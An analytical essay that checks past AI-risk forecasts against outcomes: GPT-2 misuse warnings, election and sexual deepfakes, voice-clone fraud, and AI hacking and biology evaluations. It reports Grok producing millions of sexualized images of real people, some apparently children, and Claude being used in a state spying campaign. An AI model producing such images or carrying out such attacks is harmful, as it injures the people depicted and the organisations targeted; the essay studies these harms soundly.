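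Clark says the timing was wrong because OpenAI had imagined an "evil OpenAI", an opponent with OpenAI's own skills and resources. Few such opponents exist. Misuse spread once companies offered interfaces simple enough for anyone to use, such as ChatGPT. Clark also regretted that OpenAI had tested only some of its claims. It had evidence on synthetic news but none for its warning about impersonation.

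The essay roughly calculates how fast control becomes impossible. A public estimate put the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at $50,000, which Clark doubled to be cautious. By 2024 the same training cost about $250, or $500 if doubled again. The cost had fallen 200-fold in five years, halving about every eight months. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, gave a lower figure, about $20, though this probably refers to the smallest version. At Clark's rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $500,000 five years later, which many criminals could afford even if only a few states could have paid the original price.

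Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 backfired by provoking people to build and publish copies to prove OpenAI wrong. This may be true, but the number of copies is an odd measure of failure. If OpenAI had published the model in February, there would have been fewer copies only because everyone would already have had the original. The backlash did damage only if it made researchers more willing to publish the stronger models that came later, and Clark offers no evidence on that.

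The experience made Clark wary of licences for AI developers and of any policy based on a single confident forecast, since governments rarely give up powers once they have them. Clark still stood by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor the spread of AI systems and measure their capabilities.

### The four misuses on stronger models

Later systems write far better than GPT-2, so they provide a fairer test of the original warning.

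Misleading news articles are the best documented case. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes a study of DC Weekly, a website in a Russian propaganda campaign, before and after it began using AI for its articles. After the change, the site published more articles, and its range of topics nearly doubled, which made it look more like a normal news outlet. The 880 American adults surveyed found the AI-assisted articles about as credible and persuasive as the earlier ones. AI let the propagandists produce more articles of the same quality, much as OpenAI had predicted.

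Machine-written text also became more persuasive. In 2021 CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* reported that five short messages, written by GPT-2's successor GPT-3 and selected by humans, could shift people's positions on sanctions against China. For Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), researchers had GPT-3 write its own versions of real propaganda articles from a sentence or two containing each article's main point. About 24 per cent of people who read no article agreed with the articles' claims, compared with 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's versions and 47 per cent of those who read the originals. In 2025 Clark reported in *Import AI 414* that an experiment had found Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than humans at steering people towards both correct and false answers.

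In all these experiments the researchers supplied the readers, but a real campaign has to find its own. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on X and Facebook, and to decide when each should comment or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. In October OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024, and that their operators were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster. AI companies see only what people do with their own models and have some interest in reporting that the harm is modest, but the two companies' reports agree. People now use AI to automate fake content and false identities on social media, but they have not reached the large audiences that were feared.

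AI now writes much of the spam people receive, but the effects of spam have changed less. The security firm Barracuda, working with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, estimated that AI wrote about half of the spam Barracuda detected in April 2025. The share was only 14 per cent for emails that impersonate a colleague or business partner, usually to obtain a payment. These estimates rely on AI detectors, which have the problems described above. The AI-written messages used much the same tricks as the others, so spammers seem to have used AI for better English and more variety.

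The 2019 warning looks most accurate on phishing. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues divided 101 volunteers into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. For one group, AI models searched for public information about each person and wrote a personal email without human help. Fifty-four per cent of that group clicked on the link, the same share as in the group that received emails written by human experts, compared with 12 per cent of those who received a generic message. Criminals used to reserve personalized emails for valuable targets because writing them was expensive, and cheap AI-generated text removes that obstacle.

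Text now gets less attention than fake images and video, although the Brookings article had suggested that text might be the greater problem. Even *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) opens with a fake video of a missile attack on Tel Aviv, which a former French ambassador to Israel shared.

### Wrong or early

The announcement said that OpenAI could "imagine" these misuses. It was correct about what the model could do, and the Middlebury work confirmed part of this within months. As a forecast of actual misuse, it was a false alarm over the next two years but much more accurate over six. OpenAI named no period, so its critics and defenders can each choose the one that supports their view.

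It is also convenient to call a warning "early", because a harm that has not come may always come later. To tell whether a warning was premature or mistaken, we have to look at what was limiting the misuse. If propagandists lacked readers because good text was scarce, their audiences should have grown soon after ChatGPT made good text easy to produce in late 2022. Their output grew, but the company reports from 2025 do not describe a matching growth in readers. The warning about propaganda therefore seems to have been wrong about the obstacle as well as early. The warning about targeted phishing was probably just early, because the work of writing to each victim had protected people.

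Better evidence could still change either verdict. The DC Weekly study compared one operation before and after it adopted AI. A similar comparison that counted regular readers, or the money a phishing gang stole, would be more informative than another survey of whether people find a text convincing. If audiences multiplied after an operation adopted AI, OpenAI's warning about propaganda would also have been early. If a gang sent ten times as many personalized emails but stole no more money, perhaps because banks blocked the payments, the phishing warning would have correctly predicted the ability but not the harm.

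## Predicting which harm will come: deepfake warnings since 2018

Seven months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, *Deep Fakes* by the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) warned that fake video and audio could be used to make sex videos, blackmail people, sabotage careers, sway elections, start riots and wreck negotiations. Politicians and journalists mostly took up the warning about elections. By December 2026, nobody had shown that a deepfake had decided a national election, but people had used the technology to make enormous numbers of sexual pictures of women and children, and thieves had used it to steal $25 million from a single company.

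### How the first deepfakes worked

The word "deepfake" comes from Reddit, where a user posted a tool in late 2017 for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Chesney and Citron extended the term to lifelike fakes of every kind.

Early face-swapping programs trained a neural network on many pictures of two people. One part of the network learned to reduce either face to a compact description of its pose, lighting and expression. Two other parts, one for each person, learned to redraw that person's face from such a description. To make a fake, the program reduced the first person's face in each video frame to a description, then used it to draw the second person's face in its place.

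A New York Times reporter used a program called FakeApp to put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt's body, using 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of Pratt. The result was only semi-realistic, but private people could already be targeted. One man wrote online that he had made a "pretty good" video of a girl from his high school with about 380 photos from her Instagram and Facebook accounts.

Chesney and Citron thought no restriction would hold, because making deepfakes took knowledge rather than a scarce material such as plutonium. They expected most progress to come from generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fakes and another is trained to detect them. The leading image generators of the 2020s mostly use a different method, but the fakes improved as much as Chesney and Citron had predicted. Hany Farid, who studies digital forgery at the University of California,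 Berkeley, agreed on the radio programme Science Friday that people can now hardly tell fake images and voices from real ones, and cited his laboratory's tests.

### What the warnings said

On 13 June 2019 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes. A few weeks earlier, a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had drawn millions of views on Facebook in 48 hours. The video was a "cheap fake", made with ordinary editing and no AI. The table compares the harms in Chesney and Citron's paper with those in the hearing transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019).

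| Harm | Chesney and Citron, 2018 | House hearing, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse | Most victims would probably be women | Citron's opening example |
| Fraud and sabotage | Blackmail; fake proof of a kidnapping | A fake of a chief executive on the eve of a share sale |
| Elections | "Bound to tip an outcome sooner or later" | Could disrupt a presidential campaign |
| Violence | Fake atrocities and missile alerts | Mobs at embassies and air bases |
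| Lost trust | Liars could dismiss real recordings as fake | The same |

Citron (2019) began her testimony, *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record*, with Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who had written about corruption and the persecution of minorities. In April 2018 a fake sex video of Ayyub reached millions of phones in India, and people posted her home address with it. She received rape threats and largely stopped working for a time. Citron also described Noelle Martin, an Australian who was in high school when someone began putting her face into pornographic images. The police told Martin they could do nothing.

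Adam Schiff, the Democrat who chaired the committee, began his opening statement with Russian interference in the 2016 election, then imagined a fake video of a candidate accepting a bribe. He urged social media companies not to wait until 2021 to act, "after viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections". His statement did not mention sexual abuse. Clint Watts, a specialist in influence operations, expected Russia and China to use deepfakes against American officials and institutions over the long term. He thought false videos might cause outbreaks of violence sooner.

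Most of these warnings were about what could happen. The paper's line about tipping an outcome "sooner or later" is a forecast, but it gives no date, so it can never be proved wrong. It could also be true even if any particular election were fairly safe. If a deepfake had one chance in 1,000 of tipping each of 1,000 close contests, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one being tipped.

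Tim Hwang, who ran a Harvard and MIT programme on AI ethics, preferred a testable prediction. In 2018 he arranged a wager on whether a significant deepfake would appear by the end of the year, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024). IEEE Spectrum reported that the losers would buy the winners cocktails, and that a deepfake counted only if it showed a political candidate and got more than two million views before anyone debunked it.

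No such video appeared. That December, Hwang (2018) bet in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* that deepfakes would not feature significantly in the 2020 elections either. His bet had the clear terms that the warnings lacked, but it covered only harm to elections. The video of Ayyub would not have counted, however many people saw it, because she was not a candidate.

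### Elections from 2018 to 2026

Hwang was also right about 2020. The two best-known deepfake campaigns aimed at American voters that year were warnings about fakery or the fragility of democracy, and both openly used fakes. A congressional candidate in Florida put a fake version of his opponent in an advertisement, and a non-profit group faked Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un. A month before the vote, Farid said in NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020) that "it turns out the slingshot works", comparing simple video editing to a slingshot and a deepfake to a bazooka.

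Slovakia came closest to the scenario Citron had described to Congress. Two days before its election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. The party lost in an upset, though the Munich Security Conference (2024) says the recording's role is uncertain. The winner, Smer, received about 23 per cent of the vote and Progressive Slovakia 18 per cent. To change which party came first, the recording would have had to move about one in eight of Progressive Slovakia's supporters to Smer, or more than one in five to other parties. That would be a very large effect for one audio clip, but nobody can rule it out.

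In January 2024, up to 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the Democratic primary. A Democratic consultant had ordered the calls, supposedly to raise awareness of the danger. State officials testified that the calls had no discernible effect on turnout, which was the highest in years. Total turnout is weak evidence, though, because a contested Republican primary on the same day may have raised it.

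There are at least systematic counts for 2024 as a whole. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in a worldwide database kept by WIRED. They classified each case by whether its maker meant to deceive, and estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost without AI.

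Half of the cases, 39, involved no intent to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI newsreaders to avoid government reprisals, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice. Each of the other 39 would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor. Four of these were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and the remaining 35 were deceptive political fakes, in a year when more than 60 countries voted.

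The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 16 viral cases of AI-generated content in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*. Stockwell told Parliament in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* that there was no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any election result in 2024. People who saw the fakes often already agreed with their message.

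These counts include only what journalists and researchers noticed. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, though it covers a longer period. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would still be small compared with the amount of false political material people make without AI.

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 per cent of the vote. She already had a large lead in the polls, so the result is weak evidence of how the same video could affect a close contest.

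In March 2026 the Republicans' national Senate campaign committee released an AI-generated video in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, appeared to read out his old tweets. He had written the tweets but never recorded the video. The words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny letters in a corner, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). In Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026), experts said that AI had become good enough to do real harm in the midterms. After the November vote, Javaid and CNA both reported no sign that AI had swayed it.

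### Why the effects were small

Several explanations for why deepfakes did not disrupt the 2020 US election relied on their being hard to make. CSET (2020) pointed to the time and data needed to train a model and the risk that investigators would trace a fake to its maker. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* lists difficult access to AI, more active social networks, new laws and better public awareness. By 2024 anyone could clone a voice in minutes, yet the effects of deepfakes on elections still seemed small. The difficulty of making deepfakes may have limited their number in 2020, but it probably wasn't what kept them from changing votes.

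In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that the main obstacle is that people are hard to persuade. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections that estimated their average effect on voters' choices as zero. In another experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months and found only small changes in turnout.

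This evidence is strong for ordinary campaigning but applies only partly to deepfakes. Advertisements contain what voters expect a party to say. A recording of a candidate arranging to rig an election would be news, and if people believed it, it could have a much larger effect than another advertisement. The experiments therefore show that a large amount of mediocre AI propaganda is unlikely to change an election, but they don't show what one well-timed fake could do.

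A fake also has to reach people. Simon and Altay note that voters have limited attention and mostly rely on a few sources they trust, so more false material does not mean people see more of it. The people who seek it out usually already hold the views it supports. Propagandists using synthetic text were also limited by how many people they could reach.

Anyone who wants to deceive voters has easier methods than deepfakes. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, found that cheap fakes, which are made without AI, outnumbered AI fakes seven to one in the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. In India someone made the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict victory for his rival by cutting the word "not" out of a real video. Kapoor and Narayanan infer that AI has added little to political deception. The uplift was small because the existing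 tools were already good enough.

The warnings may also have reduced the danger. Before the 2024 elections, several American states restricted political deepfakes, and large technology companies signed an agreement to combat deceptive ones. The Munich Security Conference lists these measures among its four reasons for the limited effect. They probably prevented some fakes, but most of them did not cover cheap fakes, so they cannot explain why political deceivers preferred cheap fakes.

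### Could an effect have gone unnoticed?

Some specialists reply that nobody can measure the effect well enough to call it small. David Evan Harris, who studies AI misinformation at Berkeley, told Tech Brew in *What happened to the 'AI election'?* (2024) that the public did not understand Russian interference in the 2016 election as it does today until about 2018. Deepfakes in private messages and narrowly targeted advertisements would be even harder to find. The founder of a company that sells watermarks for AI content made a similar point in the same article, though he has a commercial interest in the issue.

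Close elections support the warnings, because a small shift in votes can decide them. Hetzner (2024), in *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn*, explained the alarm by noting that Biden owed his 2020 victory to 44,000 votes across three states. About 11.7 million people voted in those states. If 22,000 of them, or about one in 530, had switched from Biden to Trump, the lead would have disappeared. The Munich Security Conference looked for an effect by comparing results with polls, but polls are often wrong by two or three percentage points, so this comparison would miss a shift of a fifth of a point.

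The same arithmetic weakens the warning, because in an election that close, bad weather, a long queue at a polling station or an ordinary lie could decide the result too. The most defensible conclusion is that no one has detected a large effect of deepfakes on a national election, and that a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

Researchers could measure the effects of some deepfakes better. American states record who voted, so someone with the call list for the fake Biden call in New Hampshire could have compared turnout among people who received it with turnout among similar people who did not. That would have measured the call's effect far more precisely than the state's total turnout.

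### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron also predicted that people caught in genuine recordings would dismiss them as fake. They called the benefit the "liar's dividend" and expected it to grow as the public learned more about deepfakes. By 2020 some experts considered this the greater danger. CNET's *Deepfakes' biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn't what you'd think* (2020) reported that the existence of deepfakes could spoil the election even if no fake of a candidate appeared.

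This part of the forecast correctly described how people would behave. In 2023 an Indian politician called a recording of himself criticizing his own party a deepfake, although independent fact-checkers found it authentic. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had produced the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally. The Atlantic Council (2024) recounts that thousands of people were there and that journalists took their own pictures. In Britain a parliamentary candidate received abuse after people wrongly concluded from an edited profile picture that he did not exist.

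The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno used five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether the tactic works. They presented real political scandals, followed by different responses from the politicians involved. Falsely calling a scandal misinformation won back some support, and worked better than an apology or silence, when people had read about the scandal, but it brought no clear benefit when they had watched a video of it.

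This is nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts, since deepfakes were supposed to discredit video. But the researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video became common. People may believe a politician's denial more readily now that they see fake videos every week, so the experiments need repeating.

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick measured doubt more directly in an earlier British experiment, which showed about 2,000 people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Only about one in six believed it, but a third were unsure, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. If vague doubt does more damage than false belief, public warnings about deepfakes may cause some of that damage. The Daily Beast reports early research that suggests they do.

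### Sexual abuse, including of children

In September 2019, three months after the House hearing, the Dutch company Deeptrace reported finding 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly twice as many as in December 2018. Of these, 96 per cent were pornographic, and all the people in the pornographic videos were women. The count covered only public websites, but it left little doubt that most people were using the technology for pornography.

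In 2024 the Munich Security Conference still relied on Deeptrace's report for an estimate that 90 per cent of deepfakes are sexual. That share is probably out of date, because the image generators released since 2022 also produce huge numbers of harmless fakes. The number of victims matters more. In a 2025 survey by the child-protection charity Thorn, one in eight of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 knew someone who had been targeted with fake nude pictures, and one in 17 had been targeted themselves.

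The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, identified 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Analysts looking harder may explain part of this 265-fold increase, but not all of it.

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not show that people made a million new fakes. According to Bloomberg, the vast majority of that year's reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in material it had collected to train AI.

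At the end of December 2025, users of X, the social network owned by Elon Musk, found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the site's AI system, to put her in a bikini or remove her clothes. Grok posted the result in the same conversation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in that time, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

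The estimate includes people in swimwear, and the group did not check whether each picture began as a photograph of a real person or whether that person had agreed, so the number of victims is unknown. X first limited image generation to paying customers and then, in mid-January, said it had blocked such edits of real people. A company can restrict its own service within days, but it can't restrict image models that people have already downloaded.

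This kind of abuse also damages politics, though not in the way Schiff had imagined. In 2024 people circulated pornographic deepfakes of female British politicians, several of whom said the pictures made them feel sick. Stockwell warned that more such cases could discourage women from standing for office. Counts of fake speeches or swayed votes would miss that effect.

### Fraud

Criminals adopted cloned voices early. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to an account in Hungary after a call from a man who sounded like his boss in Germany. The company's insurer blamed AI, although nobody published a recording that experts could examine. In January 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, made 15 transfers worth about $25 million after joining a video call with fake versions of the finance director and other colleagues.

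According to Schneier's *Entries Tagged "deepfake"*, the FBI has since warned of criminals who send a family a fake photograph or video of a relative and demand a ransom. Chesney and Citron described almost exactly this crime in 2018. The pictures often contain mistakes, such as a missing tattoo, but a frightened parent may pay before noticing.

National totals are much less reliable than these cases. Victims often cannot tell whether a caller cloned a voice or merely imitated it, and scammers pretended to be relatives in trouble long before AI. Some of the money lost to deepfake fraud would have gone to ordinary fraud instead. The Arup theft is better evidence of uplift, because the employee had suspected the original email and changed his mind when he saw familiar faces.

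### Laws against deepfakes

In 2019 Citron told the committee that American criminal law offered few ways to punish the makers of deepfakes. Victims could sue, but that was expensive, and they first had to find out who had made the fake. The law also protected websites from liability for what their users posted.

Several states acted quickly. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to deepfakes in July 2019. That October, California's governor signed two laws on the same day, one against deceptive fakes of candidates shortly before an election and one that let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Both states thus protected private victims early, but most of the country had no such protection for years.

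The federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI fakes, without consent. From May 2026 it also required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In February 2026 a law took effect in England and Wales against creating an intimate fake of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to make one, even if nobody shares it.

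Removing these pictures has limits because new ones are so easy to make. Websites recognise known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints (hashes). Farid, who helped build one such system, told Scientific American that it works fairly well for photographs of real abuse, because the same ones keep circulating. With AI, a harasser whose picture is blocked can make 100 more in 30 seconds.

The European Union has also tried to restrict the tools. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI-generated child abuse material and "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, according to the European Commission. The ban lets regulators act against companies that offer such services in Europe, but it will do much less to stop someone running a downloaded model at home.

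Laws on election deepfakes have proved harder to defend in the United States. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's newer ones, one of them for violating free speech. Courts enforcing such laws have to separate lies from satire, whereas a law on intimate images can depend on consent, which is usually much easier to establish.

### Why the attention went to elections

The early warnings predicted the technology well and included the harms that arrived. Chesney and Citron discussed harms to individuals before harms to society, and expected most victims of sexual fakes to be women. The mistake was mainly in which warnings people repeated. Citron began her testimony at the hearing with a woman whose life was already in ruins, but the Associated Press report, *Lawmakers say doctored videos pose national security threat* (2019), opened with national security and the 2020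 election.

The focus on elections was understandable. An intelligence committee deals with foreign threats, and its members remembered foreign interference in the 2016 election. Elections have fixed dates, which give journalists an occasion to print warnings, while the abuse of private people happens every day and seldom makes news. A stolen presidency would also do far more harm than any single fake picture, so the risk deserved attention even if it was unlikely. But deepfakes were already being used for sexual abuse in 2018, and politicians could have addressed both problems. The victims were mostly women, many of them not well known, and they had less influence over the agenda than members of Congress who were worried about their own campaigns.

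The difference in outcomes was also easier to foresee than it may seem. Chesney and Citron opened their paper with the example of a fake picture that showed Emma González, a survivor of a school shooting, tearing up the US Constitution. They wrote that the harm was limited because the original picture was easy to find, journalists were paying attention, and the fake was poor. Better technology removes only the third of these limits. The other two still protect a presidential candidate, who also has a staff to issue denials, but they don't protect a schoolgirl. Her classmates may also pass a picture around even when they all know it is fake.

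A political fake has to convince thousands of people to change an election result, whereas a fraudster needs to convince only one and a sexual fake can humiliate its victim without convincing anyone. By this reasoning, small elections are most at risk. Stockwell makes the same point about local contests, where voters are less committed and fewer fact-checkers are watching. The national counts of deepfakes from 2024 would probably have missed one that decided a mayor's race.

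## Predicting when danger arrives: judgements that were too reassuring

Experts have often expected AI to gain abilities in computer hacking and biology years later than it did, whereas warnings about deepfakes and elections mostly overstated the harm. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later it cut that figure to 4.7 months, and new models soon exceeded that pace too. In biology, most of the specialists in one survey thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but a model did so within months. Yet when novices tried real laboratory work that summer, those with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those with only the internet.

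### Measuring hacking ability in hours

AISI gives models a set of self-contained exercises in finding and using weaknesses in a computer system. It assigns each exercise a length, which is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the exercises and relied on specialists' estimates for the rest. From a model's success rates, it then estimates how long an exercise the model can complete 80 per cent of the time, and calls this length the model's time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, the time horizon was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

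AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* published the eight-month figure and also found that models completed half of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. The February estimate of 4.7 months covered the period since late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

If a time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. The table applies this to AISI's two estimates and to software engineering tasks measured by METR, a research non-profit. The last column starts from Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 16 minutes.

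| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to reach 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 39 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 23 months |
| METR's software tasks | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 21 months |

An official planning two years ahead would have prepared for an eightfold increase based on the November estimate, but a 34-fold increase based on the February one. The February rate also moved the projected date when AI could complete eight-hour hacking tasks from the end of 2028 to the summer of 2027.

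In spring 2026 two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI had only six exercises that took experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did so with the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process.

Six exercises are too few to show how far the time horizon had moved. A model able to solve 60 per cent of all eight-hour exercises would solve all six in a random set about 5 per cent of the time, and one able to solve 80 per cent would do so 26 per cent of the time. METR had the same difficulty with software tasks. Understanding AI reported that METR's estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

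The February revision was more robust. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model released before Mythos Preview was left out. But AISI said it could not tell whether the newest results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, or how well the models would do against defended systems. Its practice networks were then small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

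AISI then built harder tests. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2 December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest practice network AISI had built. The network imitates the systems of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

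### What "unlikely" meant

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, also expected some of this to come later. In January 2024, its *Impact of AI on cyber threat* said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years, but that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. In May 2025, its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* called fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said skilled people would need to stay involved.

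British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" for a probability of 25 to 35 per cent, though the word sounds like a dismissal. A company that put off improving its defences because the NCSC had called such attacks unlikely was ignoring at least a one in four chance of one. The analysts had also written that "Technical surprise is likely."

The May assessment's forecast may still turn out to be right. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. People still chose the targets and approved the important steps, so the attack was not fully automated, but it came much closer than a reader of the assessment might have expected within six months.

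The NCSC has since become more worried. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) reported in November that the agency thought AI malware was likely to hit British infrastructure by 2028. On 1 December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the agency now considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, which would include its own, likely to be out of date.

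### Maintainers and AI bug reports

Maintainers of free software changed their minds faster. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. The project paid outsiders who reported security flaws. In May 2025 Stenberg wrote on LinkedIn that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI's help, and that he would ban anyone who sent what he called "AI slop". That July he estimated that slop made up about a fifth of the year's reports and only about one report in 20 described a real vulnerability.

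In September a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent Stenberg a long list of possible flaws he had found with AI tools. Stenberg praised the list, and curl's developers made about 50 fixes because of it. But the slop kept coming, and in January 2026 Stenberg ended the payments to discourage it. By April he was saying that good reports had largely replaced the slop and he was spending hours a day on them.

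Maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, described a similar change. Greg Kroah-Hartman said in March 2026 that AI reports had been obviously wrong a few months earlier, but that real ones had suddenly taken their place. Another maintainer, Willy Tarreau, said the Linux security list had gone from two or three reports a week two years earlier to five to ten a day, most of them correct.

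Stenberg's statement of May 2025 probably described the reports he received accurately. But most of the senders were hoping for easy money and did not check the AI's output, so their reports showed what careless people could do with AI. Rogers had better tools and knew enough to discard false findings. An attacker needs only one real flaw and has every reason to check it, so skilled users' results are a better measure of the danger than the average report.

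### Early studies of biological uplift

In early 2024 two experiments tested whether language models would help people plan a biological attack. RAND, an American research institute, had small teams spend seven weeks planning fictional attacks. Some teams could use a language model and the internet, and others only the internet. Experts rated how feasible the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

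OpenAI set written tasks for 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for biologists with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift, and called the result inconclusive because neither difference was statistically significant. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had set too strict a standard of significance by correcting for the number of outcomes it tested.

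A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so finding no significant difference does not show that there is none. The two studies were reasonable evidence that 2023 models did not greatly help people plan on paper. They provided little evidence about later models, or about whether anyone could carry out the plans.

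### A virology test passed years early

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems that arise in experiments with viruses, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. On the questions without images, experts were right only 21.1 per cent of the time, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a more recent AI model. A model can therefore score higher than the experts and still get most of the answers wrong.

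The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions about world events) when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most participants expected it after 2030. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had done it, and AI could probably also write good long answers to questions on biological threats, a second ability the survey asked about.

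The median expert also put the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists by early 2026. Taken literally, these figures mean the April result should have raised the experts' estimate fivefold.

It apparently did not. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey that asked a similar question after o3 had reached the level of the top team. The median answer was again 0.3 per cent, though the two medians are not strictly comparable because the later survey had a different mix of participants and a slightly wider definition of the outbreak. One likely explanation is that the experts in the first survey had assumed a model good enough to pass the test would also be useful in a laboratory, and the score seemed less alarming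 when it came without any visible change in what amateurs could do.

Events will not soon show which estimate was better, because a decade without such an epidemic is likely under either. The chance is 97 per cent if the annual risk is 0.3 per cent, and 86 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.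 Nobody taught them the techniques. The three core tasks represented stages in making a virus, but participants worked with a type that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 69 per cent managed to grow cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, though this difference fell just short of significance. The AI group also got further through the work, with a larger share completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

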